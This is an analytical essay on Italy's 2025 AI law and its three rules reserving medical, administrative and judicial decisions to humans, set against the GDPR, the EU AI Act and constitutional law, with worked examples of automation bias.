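# Reserving final decisions to humans in Italian medicine, justice and public administration

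## The three rules and the concepts needed to judge them

Law 132/2025 is Italy's national law on artificial intelligence. It is dated 23 September 2025 and took effect on 10 October 2025, according to *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025), an English summary by the law firm Orrick. Three short provisions, on medicine, public administration and the courts, let professionals use AI but impose a decision reservation, a rule that a human must make the decision, whatever help a machine gives. Italian legal scholars call the general principle behind such rules *riserva di umanità*, "reservation of humanity". The law also covers many other subjects, from the use of health data in research to a public investment of up to one billion euros in technology companies.

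In plain terms, the official text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), provides as follows:

- Under Article 7, AI may support doctors in prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but the decision always belongs to a doctor.
- Under Article 14, public offices may use AI to help prepare their decisions, but a person keeps the power to decide and alone answers for the result.
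- Under Article 15, only a magistrate may decide what the law means, what the facts and evidence prove and what measure to adopt.

In Italian, a *magistrato* is a member of the judiciary, which includes public prosecutors as well as judges. A *provvedimento* is the formal measure by which a court or public authority decides a matter, such as a judgment, a building permit or the refusal of a benefit.

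Italian doctors signed diagnoses and Italian judges signed judgments long before October 2025. The three rules may have added to the law or to daily practice, or they may only have stated what was already the case. To judge which, readers need to know who in Italy could apply the rules and what "deciding" means when a machine is involved.

### The courts and the bodies around them

Italy has several separate sets of courts. The ordinary courts hear civil and criminal cases. Justices of the peace, who are honorary judges, hear minor cases and tribunals hear more serious ones; courts of appeal then review both the facts and the law, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *National justice systems*. The Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, considers only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

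Disputes with public authorities mostly go to other courts. Italian law distinguishes an individual right from a "legitimate interest", which is a person's interest in seeing an authority use its powers lawfully. A company that bids for a public contract has no right to win it, but it can insist that the authority choose the winner by the rules. The administrative courts hear disputes over legitimate interests, with the regional administrative courts (*Tribunali amministrativi regionali*, or TAR) at first instance and the Council of State on appeal. Tax disputes have their own courts, also with a first instance and an appeal. The European e-Justice Portal's *National specialised courts* describes a further appeal from the specialised courts to the Court of Cassation on points of law.

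Decisions of the Council of State, however, can go to the Court of Cassation only on questions of jurisdiction, under Article 111 of the Constitution (*The Constitution of the Republic of Italy*, the English version published by the President's office, the Quirinale). The Council of State therefore normally makes the final decision within Italy on whether an authority used an algorithm lawfully. It also advises on matters of administrative law.

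The *Consiglio superiore della magistratura* (CSM) and the Ministry of Justice share the running of the ordinary courts. The CSM is the self-governing council of ordinary judges and prosecutors, and it recruits, assigns, promotes and disciplines them. The President of the Republic chairs it. Judges and prosecutors elect two thirds of its elected members, and Parliament elects the rest. The Ministry manages the services the courts depend on, including staff, buildings and software. According to the Quirinale's *The Superior Council of the Judiciary*, the CSM also gives its opinion on government bills about the justice system and may make proposals on how the Ministry organises those services.

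AI falls on both sides of this division. A program that summarises case files is office equipment, which the Ministry manages, but it may also affect how a judge reasons, and the CSM is responsible for protecting judges' independence. Law 132 gives the Ministry the larger role by having it authorise any trial or use of AI systems in the ordinary courts until the European rules on AI apply in full. In *La giustizia di fronte alla sfida tecnologica*, the introduction to a special issue of the law journal *Questione Giustizia*, Civinini (2026) reports that contributors trace how the Ministry came to hold a monopoly over technological innovation in the courts and argue that this monopoly is unconstitutional.

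In March 2026, voters rejected a constitutional reform that would have given judges and prosecutors separate careers, divided the CSM in two and set up a new disciplinary court (Rogal 2026, *Meloni admits defeat as Italians reject judicial reform in major referendum*). The "no" side took 53.75 per cent of the vote, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*. Judges and prosecutors therefore still form one profession under one council, and Article 15 binds a prosecutor who decides whether to seek a trial as well as the judge who hears it. The CSM has authority only over the ordinary judiciary, so its instructions on AI do not govern the judges of the Council of State.

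Medicine has no equivalent of the CSM with power over individual decisions. Most Italians receive care through the *Servizio sanitario nazionale*, the public health service, which covers the whole population. The state sets its basic principles, and the regions legislate on the rest and run most of the services. AGENAS, the *Agenzia nazionale per i servizi sanitari regionali*, is the national agency that supports the regions. Article 10 of Law 132 puts AGENAS in charge of designing, building and operating a national AI platform, meant to offer doctors "non-binding suggestions" in their everyday practice and to help patients find services at local health centres. The agency has to do this within its existing budget and staff. It was also in some turmoil when Law 132 was published. The same issue of the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025) carried Law 133, which confirmed an emergency decree placing AGENAS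 under a commissioner.

Two European Union laws apply alongside the Italian one. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a directly applicable law on artificial intelligence. It places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that courts, benefit offices and hospitals use. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

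### Three ways to share a decision with a machine

Suppose a passenger whose train arrived two hours late asks the railway company for a refund. The company has a program that reads such claims and compares them with the timetable and the conditions of carriage.

The company may let the program decide alone. The program reads the claim, rejects it and sends the letter, and no employee sees the case unless the passenger complains.

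The machine may instead propose a decision for a human to confirm. For example, a clerk opens a file and finds "refuse" already filled in, with a draft letter underneath. She can send the draft with one click, but to change the answer she has to reopen the claim, look up the train and write a new letter.

In the remaining arrangement, the human decides and consults the machine. The clerk reads the passenger's account, checks the train and forms a view. If she is unsure whether a strike counts as an exception, she asks the program about it and weighs the answer with everything else.

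A decision reservation plainly excludes the first arrangement, but its effect on the other two is much harder to state. In both, a named employee had the power to decide and used it, and the passenger receives the same letter. The two differ in whether she saw the machine's answer before forming her own, and in how hard it was for her to disagree. Files contain little evidence of either. All three Italian rules treat AI as an aid to a human decision. That description fits the clerk who consults and, read generously, the clerk who confirms.

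International guidance for judges does not remove the difficulty. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body, has issued guidelines on generative AI in courts, which Civinini quotes at length. They bar judges from delegating legal reasoning or the evaluation of evidence, and allow generative systems only for auxiliary or preparatory tasks. They also require judges to examine AI output carefully before incorporating it in a decision, which implies that some machine-written text will end up in judgments. A judge who reads an AI draft closely and adopts it is confirming a proposal, and the guidelines allow this for preparatory work provided the examination is real.

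Civinini cites a survey of European court technology by the same Council of Europe body, which found no automated "robot justice" system in operation. The more advanced tools analyse documents, write summaries and pick out information relevant to the decision. A ban on robot judges alone would therefore change little in current practice. Article 15's practical effect depends on what it requires of a judge who has an AI-generated summary or draft. Likewise, the effect of the rules for medicine and public administration depends on what they require of a doctor with a flagged scan or an official with a ranked list of applicants.

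### Automation bias

The reason to doubt the examination is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it in front of them, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The clerk makes the first mistake when she refuses a valid claim even though the passenger's stamped ticket is in the file, and the second when she accepts a forged ticket because the program did not flag it.

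The clerk doesn't have to be lazy to stop checking every claim thoroughly. Suppose the program is right in 95 claims out of 100 and a thorough check takes ten minutes. Checking all 100 would take her almost seventeen hours and turn up five errors. After a few weeks of finding the program right nearly every time, she will check less. This does no harm for most claims, but the five that the program gets wrong don't look different from the others.

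Whether a person agrees with the program therefore doesn't prove that they are biased towards it or careful. Suppose the program gets five of 100 claims wrong, and two clerks each overrule it five times. The first clerk overrules it in exactly the five cases where it was wrong, so every passenger gets the correct answer. The second overrules it in five cases where it was right and lets the five errors through, so ten passengers get a wrong answer, twice as many as if the company had sent the program's letters unread. Both clerks agreed with the program 95 per cent of the time. The second clerk also shows a distrust of good advice, the opposite failing, which can do as much harm. To tell the clerks apart, an observer has to know the correct answer to each claim independently of both the clerk and the program. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment, but a court usually can't when it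 has only a single signed decision in front of it.

Automation bias can defeat the purpose of a decision reservation without anyone openly breaking the rule. A clerk who at first only consults the program may drift into confirming its proposals. Once she confirms them without reading them, she has left the decision to the machine, even though her name is still on the letter.

### Three tests for a rule

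Whether a decision reservation does any work breaks down into three questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

*Does the rule forbid something otherwise allowed?* A rule passes this test if a hospital, a ministry or a court could lawfully have done something on 9 October 2025, the last day before Law 132 took effect, that the new article prohibited the next day. It fails if the Constitution, European law or earlier Italian law already prohibited the same thing, however firm the rule's wording. This question has to be settled from legal texts and earlier rulings, not by experiment. Article 3 of the law gives reason to doubt that the rules add anything, because it states that the law creates no new obligations beyond those of the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. How far that clause reaches, and whether it covers the duties of a doctor or a judge, is open to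 argument.

Enforcing a decision reservation requires a person entitled to complain, a body competent to hear the complaint and a consequence if the complaint succeeds. Under Article 113 of the Constitution, a citizen can always challenge an act of the public administration in court, and an administrative court can annul it. A party to a lawsuit can appeal and cite the constitutional requirement that every judicial measure state its reasons. The Minister of Justice can also start disciplinary proceedings against the magistrate before the CSM. A patient who has suffered harm can sue for damages in the ordinary courts. Law 132 also names the national cybersecurity agency, the *Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale*, as the authority that inspects AI systems and imposes sanctions, within the limits of Italian and European law. However, the agency's remit is the systems, while a decision reservation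 applies to the person who uses them.

To enforce such a rule, a complainant needs a way to bring a challenge and must also show that the human did not really decide, even though the signature on the document is evidence that she did. If nobody can prove a breach, the rule is unenforceable in practice, even if courts could apply it in principle.

*Does it change what people do?* A rule does this if doctors, officials and magistrates act differently because of it, by checking more, recording their own view before they look at the machine's, refusing certain tools or buying other ones. The evidence is thinnest on this question. By early October 2026 the law had been in force for just under a year, too short a time for good before-and-after comparisons. Most of what researchers know comes from studies of how people treat machine advice in general. These studies can show whether putting a human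 in charge tends to produce real checking, but they cannot isolate the effect of an Italian statute. Civinini also describes a spreading "shadow AI", in which judges use commercial chatbots, or the Copilot assistant that comes with the courts' office software, without any rules or supervision. She gives no figure for how many Italian judges do so.

A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. It may forbid nothing new and still be enforceable, because it gives courts a clearer text to cite than the earlier general principles. It may forbid something new but go unenforced. It may even change conduct without any sanction, if hospitals and ministries rewrite their instructions to match. A rule that fails all three tests is declaratory, meaning that it states a principle without changing the law or the conduct of the people it addresses. Calling a rule declaratory is only a mild criticism,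 since Article 1 presents Law 132 as a law that lays down principles, and legislatures sometimes state a principle so that later rules can build on it. But a declaratory rule gives patients and litigants no protection they did not already have.

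## What each rule says, word by word

Articles 7(5), 14(2) and 15(1) word what looks like one idea in three different ways. Under Article 7, the decision is "always left" (*sempre rimessa*) to those who practise the medical profession, while under Article 15 it is "always reserved" (*sempre riservata*) to the *magistrato*. Article 14 uses neither verb and requires respect for the autonomy and decision-making power of "the person". The table follows the official text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale.

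| | Medicine: Article 7(5) | Public administration: Article 14(2) | Courts: Article 15(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Those who practise the medical profession | "The person", with no office or rank specified | The magistrato |
| What the human keeps | "The decision" in prevention, diagnosis, treatment and choice of therapy | Autonomy and the power to decide; sole responsibility for measures and procedures | "Every decision" on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures |
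| What the machine may do | Support those processes | Serve as an instrument and support for the work of issuing measures | No list in 15(1); 15(2) mentions organising services, simplifying judicial work and ancillary administration |
| Accompanying duties | Inform the patient that AI is in use (7(3)); keep systems and data reliable, checked and up to date (7(6)) | Let those concerned know how the AI works and trace its use (14(1)); technical, organisational and training measures (14(3)) | None towards the parties; the Minister of Justice promotes training (15(4)) |

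Under Article 7, the medical rule, AI systems give support *lasciando impregiudicata la decisione*, "leaving the decision unprejudiced". The phrase normally means that a matter stays open until the competent person settles it. Nothing else in Article 7 supports a stricter reading, under which the doctor must also come to the decision with an open mind. A doctor who sees "benign" on the screen before she looks at the scan no longer does so, but the article does not, for example, require hospitals to hold back the AI's answer until she has recorded her own.

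Article 14 makes the person "the only one responsible" for the measures and the procedures in which an office has used AI. A procedure, *procedimento*, includes all the steps leading to a measure, from the application through the inquiries to the draft, so the official is responsible for those steps as well as the final measure. *Responsabile* can mean "in charge of" as well as "answerable for", and the official's liability depends largely on other laws.

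Taken literally, this sentence of Article 14(2) might leave public offices little to automate. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, quotes the legal scholar Carloni, who thinks the rule, if one accepts all its implications, goes well beyond keeping a human in the loop. In his view it would rule out any significant use of AI in decisions addressed to particular people, because human mastery of the whole procedure cancels the speed and bulk processing that make AI attractive. However, Article 14(1) directs offices to use AI to become more efficient and shorten their procedures, so a court is unlikely to read paragraph 2 as forbidding such use.

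Article 15(1) is the most detailed of the three. Its list covers nearly every intellectual step towards a judgment, and "every decision" includes smaller choices made during a case, such as whether a document proves anything. The list does not mention summarising the file, searching for precedents or writing out the reasons. Flick, in *Intelligenza artificiale e processo*, a December 2025 lecture for a course at Italy's school for magistrates, calls the wording of the reservation ambiguous. He expects courts to use machines to analyse witness statements, find the relevant rules and precedents and write drafts. Article 15 does not separate such preparatory work from the work that belongs to the judge, and Flick sees a need to do so.

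### The duties that come with the rules

Article 7(3) gives patients the right to know that AI technologies are in use. It does not specify who must tell them, when or in what form, or whether they may refuse. Article 13(2) requires lawyers and other professionals to describe, in "clear, simple and exhaustive" language, the AI systems they use. Galgani doubts that even this duty has much force, because Article 13 sets no penalty and a failure to disclose has practically no consequence unless a glaring error reveals the use of AI. Article 7(3) sets no penalty either.

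Under Article 7(6), AI systems in health care and the data they use must be reliable, and must be checked and updated periodically to reduce errors and improve patient safety. The paragraph sets no interval and does not specify who must do the checking, so a hospital, a software supplier and a regional health authority could each assume that the duty falls on one of the others.

Public offices have two duties of openness under Article 14(1). *Conoscibilità* ("knowability") means that the people concerned can find out how the AI works, and *tracciabilità* ("traceability") means that they can establish where the office used it. An office could meet one duty without the other. It might publish a full description of its software but keep no record of the files in which officials relied on it, or it might mark every such file "prepared with AI" without explaining how the AI works.

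Neither Article 7 nor Article 15 requires traceability, and it isn't among the general principles in Article 3(3), which include knowability, transparency and explainability. This omission affects enforcement more than any other difference between the three rules. A person who wants to show that a human only rubber-stamped a machine's proposal needs to know that there was a proposal, what it contained and when the human saw it. An applicant for a benefit can demand at least part of this under Article 14. A patient can ask whether the hospital used AI but can't rely on Article 7 for a record of what the program suggested. Article 15 doesn't give a party to a lawsuit the right to ask whether the court used AI.

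Two of the three articles cover training. Public offices must take technical, organisational and training measures to ensure that AI is used responsibly (Article 14(3)). The Minister of Justice promotes courses on AI and its benefits and risks when he draws up the guidelines for magistrates' training. He also looks after the training of administrative staff (Article 15(4)). Article 7 contains no training duty for doctors, although Article 24 instructs the government to provide for courses run by professional bodies.

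### What the text leaves open

None of the three articles defines "decision". Burelli (2026) points out in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana* that Article 2 defines only "AI system", "data" and "AI models", and refers readers to the AI Act for everything else. The AI Act doesn't define "decision" either. Its definition of an AI system, which Law 132 adopts, adds to the confusion by listing "decisions" among the outputs such a system can generate, along with predictions, content and recommendations. The Italian law therefore uses "decision" both for something a machine can produce and for something only a human may take.

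A court could interpret "decision" formally or substantively. On the formal view, the decision is the act with legal effect, and whoever signs it has decided. On the substantive view, the decision is the choice between possible answers, so a person who never considered a different answer has not decided. The railway clerk who sends the pre-written refusal without reading it complies with a rule that reserves the decision to a human only on the formal view.

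Article 3(3) may not fill the gap, because its scope is ambiguous. It requires developers and users to respect "human autonomy and decision-making power" and to ensure human oversight and intervention, but it concerns *i sistemi e i modelli di intelligenza artificiale per finalità generali* ("artificial intelligence systems and models for general purposes"). The phrase "for general purposes" can describe the models alone or the systems too. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. If the phrase describes both nouns, the principle leaves out a program built only to read mammograms, which is the kind of tool doctors are likely to encounter.

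Article 3(5) rules out obligations "for" AI systems and models beyond those in the AI Act. On a narrow reading, this protects makers and suppliers from additional Italian requirements for their products but does not affect the duties of doctors, officials and magistrates. A wide reading would extend the clause to the duties of anyone who uses a system, so Articles 7(3) and 14(1) could require nothing beyond what the AI Act already requires. The narrow reading fits the wording better. The wide reading would also leave the traceability duty with little effect on ordinary office software, on which the AI Act places few requirements.

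Articles 7, 14 and 15 set no penalty, and they do not void a measure that a machine in effect decided. Article 26 of the same law, by contrast, introduces a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-generated images, videos or voices without the victim's consent. Article 24 leaves several questions of sanctions and liability to later government decrees, including how a person's "actual level of control" over a system should affect criminal liability.

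Article 14(4) also requires public offices to meet their duties with the staff, equipment and funds they already have. Article 27 applies the same condition to the whole law except Article 21, which gives the foreign ministry 300,000 euros a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI pilot projects. A small town hall that wants to record its use of AI properly and train its staff therefore has to take the money from elsewhere in its budget.

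### Nurses, other health workers and the different courts

Article 7(5) leaves the decision to *gli esercenti la professione medica*, meaning doctors. On the ordinary meaning of the words, this does not include nurses, midwives or physiotherapists. The law has a broader term, "health professionals" (*professionisti sanitari*), which Article 10 distinguishes from "doctors" (*medici*) when it lists the users of the national AI platform.

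The words "medical profession" in Article 7(5) can lead to opposite results. They may mean that once AI supports any step in prevention, diagnosis or treatment, a doctor has to take the decision, even where a nurse would normally do so. Or the article may cover only doctors' decisions, in which case a nurse's decisions are not reserved to a human at all. Parliament noticed a similar problem in Article 10, where the government's bill described the platform's suggestions as "non-binding" only for doctors. The final text adds the same words for other health professionals, but Parliament did not make a matching change to Article 7(5). The addition shows that Parliament wanted nurses to keep their own judgement too. This is a fair argument for reading "medical profession" to include nurses, though that reading stretches the words.

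The position of the courts is clearer, because Article 15(1) applies to "judicial activity" and to the magistrato without limiting either, and administrative judges are magistrati too. The reservation therefore binds the Council of State as well as a criminal tribunal. Only Article 15(3), on the Ministry's authorisation of AI systems, is confined to the ordinary courts. A sentence in the bill left the use of AI in the other courts to their own rules, but the final text omits it. The reservation therefore binds those courts, but no provision says who approves their AI tools.

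### How the wording changed between 2024 and 2025

The government presented its bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024. The Senate passed an amended version on 20 March 2025, the Chamber of Deputies amended it again on 25 June, and the Senate gave final approval on 17 September. Parliament changed the provisions on courts and on informing patients but left the wording of Article 14(2) as it was in the original bill.

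The bill allowed AI in the courts "exclusively" for organising and simplifying judicial work and for research into case law and legal scholarship. A separate paragraph reserved to the magistrato "the decision" on the interpretation of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence and the adoption of every measure. In the final text, Parliament loosened the limits on AI tools by removing "exclusively" and the closed list of uses. It also moved the reservation to the start and slightly tightened it, adding the *application* of the law to what the magistrato must decide and replacing "the decision" with "every decision".

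Patients lost more. The bill gave them the right to know that AI was in use, to learn about its diagnostic and therapeutic advantages, and to receive information on the "decision-making logic" behind it, but only the right to know about its use remains. The clause on advantages oddly did not mention risks, and few patients will miss it. The clause on logic would have given a patient grounds to ask why a program had classed her as low-risk.

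European law is the most likely reason for both changes. An EU directive requires member states to send draft technical rules to the European Commission, which can reply with a "detailed opinion" if it sees a conflict with EU law. The Commission sent one on 4 November 2024. *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (Burelli, 2025), citing a parliamentary record, reports that the opinion formally concerned two other provisions: a preference for data centres on Italian soil and a duty to label AI-generated content. Other Italian legal writing records three further invitations from the Commission to amend the bill, on health care, the professions and the courts. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission attached these invitations as comments rather than as formal objections.

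Burelli made the legal case against both provisions. Under the AI Act, systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law are high-risk but permitted under conditions. She argued that member states have no power to add a further restriction by confining judges to other uses. She also argued that the patient's right to information overlapped with the AI Act and the GDPR and went beyond them. She predicted that Parliament would keep the articles on health care and justice for political reasons and remove explicit limits on systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. The removal of "exclusively" fits this prediction.

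Galgani also objects to the bill's version on practical grounds, because nobody can reliably separate "instrumental" tasks from deciding. In an example she takes from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, software that only transcribes a hearing falls outside the high-risk category, but software that also summarises it or picks out the main arguments begins to do part of the judge's work. She expected a ban based on such an uncertain distinction to drive judges to use AI without admitting it.

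Two weeks after the Commission's opinion, the Senate's justice committee approved the bill with observations that took up points from every party group, according to the Senato's *Resoconto sommario n. 204* (2024). The bill originally required courts to interpret the law in conformity with EU law in general, while the final Article 1(2) refers specifically to the AI Act. Burelli (2026), in *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, traces this change to members of parliament. Article 3(5), which disclaims new obligations, was not in the original bill either.

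### Three invented cases

A 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department of a public hospital with back pain. A triage program uses his age, pulse, blood pressure and symptoms to give him a low urgency score. The nurse at the desk accepts the score, and four hours pass before a doctor sees him and finds a tear in his aorta.

If triage is part of diagnosis or treatment, Article 7(5), read literally, required a doctor to make the decision, and the hospital broke the rule. This result is strange, because Article 7 would not have applied if the nurse had given the man the same low priority without a computer. If triage only puts patients in order, Article 7(5) does not apply, and the hospital could let the program rank the queue without the nurse. Parliament seems to have intended neither result. The most sensible reading is that a qualified person must make the choice, but the text does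 not quite provide for it.

The man has better arguments under the surrounding paragraphs. The hospital had to tell him it was using AI, and the system had to be reliable and periodically checked. Article 7(2) also forbids AI systems that condition access to care on discriminatory criteria, which would matter if the program scored older patients or women too low. Because the hospital is public, he could also argue, as a private clinic's patient could not, that it is a public administration providing a service and owes him traceability under Article 14(1).

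A civil judge has to decide whether a builder must pay for a leaking roof. She uploads the file to a program that returns a complete draft judgment, with a summary of the evidence, an interpretation of the guarantee and a conclusion in the builder's favour based on his expert's report. She reads the draft for twenty minutes, changes two sentences and signs it.

Whether the judge complied depends on which of two scholarly readings is right. Galgani reads Article 15(1) as allowing AI throughout judicial activity, as long as the magistrato is accountable for the decisions. Grimaldi, whose view Galgani reports and rejects as utopian, reads it as an absolute ban on AI at the core of judging. On his reading, the judge broke the rule as soon as she let the program weigh the two experts, however carefully she read the result. The text supports Galgani's reading, since the opening of Article 15(1)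 presupposes that courts use AI, and Parliament deleted the word that would have confined AI to minor tasks.

Accountability alone is too low a standard, though. The article reserves to the judge "every decision" on the assessment of evidence, and she can hardly have assessed the owner's expert report if she knew it only from a summary in a draft that rejected it. If she had opened both reports and compared them, the same draft with the same two corrections would be much easier to defend. The owner has no way of finding out whether she did. Article 13(2) requires his lawyer to tell him about any AI used on his case, but Article 15 places no such duty on the court.

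A town's housing office uses software to check applications for help with rent. The software counts a loan from a woman's brother as earnings and proposes refusing her application. An official signs the refusal along with 59 others in a four-hour afternoon, an average of four minutes each.

Article 14 applies only to AI systems, which, under the AI Act's definition, infer from their input how to generate their output. A program that compares income with a fixed threshold, following instructions its programmers wrote out in full, may not meet that definition. The woman would then have no claim under Article 14, even though the mistake and the hurried signature would be the same.

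If the software is AI, the official clearly had the power to decide, and on the formal view she used it each of the sixty times she signed. But Article 14(2) also requires the office to respect her autonomy in how it uses AI. An office arguably fails to do so if it expects sixty signatures in an afternoon, or makes an official ask her superior before she can depart from the software's proposal. The woman could complain about how the office organised the work, without having to prove what the official was thinking.

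Traceability could give her the evidence, but Article 14(1) does not specify what an office must record. She would learn little from a note that the office used AI. A log of when the software made its proposal, when the official opened the file and when the official signed would show whether anyone had looked at the loan.

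## Whether the rules add anything to European and constitutional law

The woman in the last example could have challenged a careless, machine-made refusal before Law 132 existed. European data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions since a 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced in May 2018, and the Italian Constitution has bound judges and public offices since 1948. Articles 7, 14 and 15 therefore add a new prohibition only where older law let a court, an office or a hospital leave the decision to a machine.

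### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a public benefit has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

Organisations may still fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

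Article 22 covers decisions that rest "solely" on a machine. Under the guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article just by having an employee click "confirm". For the decision to fall outside it, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost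 always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, which alone knew how the score worked, had argued that it decided nothing. If the Court had agreed, nobody would have owed the woman the protection of Article 22, because the lender could have said that its staff made the decision.

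The ruling gives European law a substantive idea of a decision, which the three Italian articles lack, but the Court did not explain how much reliance counts as relying "strongly". A high rate of agreement can't be enough, because a careful clerk would also agree with a good program nearly every time. If a town bought fraud scores from a company and its officials refused almost everyone above a certain score, the score would probably count as the decision. The ruling is less certain to cover a radiologist who nearly always accepts a program's finding of "benign", because the Court was dealing with contracts.

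When Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) as a right to an understandable explanation of how the system actually used their data to reach its result. Patients therefore keep part of what Parliament deleted from the Italian bill, but only where the decision was in effect automated.

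Article 22 has gaps. It protects only individuals, so a company that loses a public tender can't rely on it. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. A separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts, and Galgani lists its Article 11 alongside Article 22 among the sources of human oversight.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, or if it belongs to a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I, which cover medical devices.

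Point 8 of Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to particular facts. *Giustizia e intelligenza artificiale tra l’AI ACT e il disegno di legge* (D'Angiolella, 2025) gives a longer list for this point, which includes systems that assess the likelihood that someone committed an offence. *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia* (Longo, 2026) quotes shorter, more general wording. Point 5 covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The triage program in the invented case falls under point 5, as does the housing software if it counts as AI. Annex III does not list building permits or public tenders.

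A system on the list can still escape the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions. Canzio (2026), in *Indagini e giudizio fra regolamento (UE) 2024/1689 (AI Act)*, sets out the four kinds of task that qualify:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
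- preparing for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from high-risk classification, so a benefits program that evaluates applicants' personal circumstances would normally stay high-risk. Longo describes the classification as a presumption that the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can rebut. He expects providers to find this difficult because people habitually rely too much on automation, so a provider has to allow for a judge who treats a preparatory summary as the answer.

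The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 draw fine distinctions between functions that a single legal database could offer. According to Galgani, they treat a search tool that helps a judge interpret the law as high-risk. A tool that summarises published judgments and search results may qualify for the exemption as a narrow procedural task, and a plain keyword search falls outside the high-risk category altogether.

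Article 14, on human oversight, governs the design of high-risk systems. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, a term that Article 14 uses but none of the three Italian articles does.

Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital, court or public office has to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It has to monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must also tell them that it is using the system. The owner of the leaking roof would therefore learn that the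 court had used a high-risk program, which the Italian Article 15 doesn't guarantee. Article 86, as Canzio and Longo both note, adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. This right covers only Annex III systems, so a patient whose doctor used an ordinary diagnostic device doesn't have it.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 reserves a decision to a human. Under these articles alone, a benefits office could let a program refuse applications by itself if a trained official watched it and could step in. The closest European counterpart to the Italian rules is recital 61, under which final decision-making in the courts must remain a human-driven activity. A recital explains a regulation but has no binding force of its own.

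### The years before the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for systems in Annex I products. The Omnibus, an EU package that simplifies digital legislation, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Galgani reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Public authorities may have longer for older systems, because Article 111 of the 2024 text gives them until August 2030 unless the design changes significantly.

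Law 132 has no such delay. Its three reservations took effect on 10 October 2025, almost 26 months before the Annex III duties and almost 34 months before those for medical devices. Until those duties apply, the AI Act does not oblige a hospital to appoint a trained overseer or a court to keep logs. A patient can already rely on Article 7(3) of Law 132 to find out that a hospital uses AI, and an applicant can ask a public office to trace its use under Article 14(1). The GDPR and the safety rules for medical devices also continue to apply.

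Iannone (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sull'IA*, described this interim period as a regulatory gap for the courts, which the CSM had filled with recommendations on 8 October 2025. She calls these recommendations soft law, meaning they are not binding. When she wrote, in November 2025, the gap was due to last nine more months, and the Omnibus later extended it by sixteen.

The delay also extends the Ministry of Justice's power to authorise AI tools, which lasts until the AI Act applies in full. Galgani points out that the postponement could justify longer trials of tools not certified under the European standards. Article 15(1) matters more during the delay partly because judges may be using less tested software.

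### The constitutional basis

Article 101 of the Constitution makes judges subject only to the law, which protects them against orders from ministers and superiors. De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, explains how software could bypass that protection. If the Ministry supplied a research tool set to discard every ruling that departed from the Court of Cassation's main line, judges who could not see the selection criteria would unknowingly follow somebody else's choice. They would still be taking "every decision" themselves, as Article 15(1) requires.

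Article 111 of the Constitution requires reasons for every judicial measure. Under Article 116 of the code of civil procedure, judges assess evidence by "prudent appreciation". Article 192 of the code of criminal procedure requires them to explain in their reasons what the evidence showed and which criteria they used. De Robbio also cites Article 220 of the same code, which bars expert reports on a defendant's character or tendency to offend, and concludes that a judge may not delegate this assessment to experts or any other third party. D'Angiolella argues that the Constitution as a whole assumes a human judge. The state appoints individuals as judges by competition, they cannot be removed at will, and the fair trial in Article 111 presupposes an impartial person.

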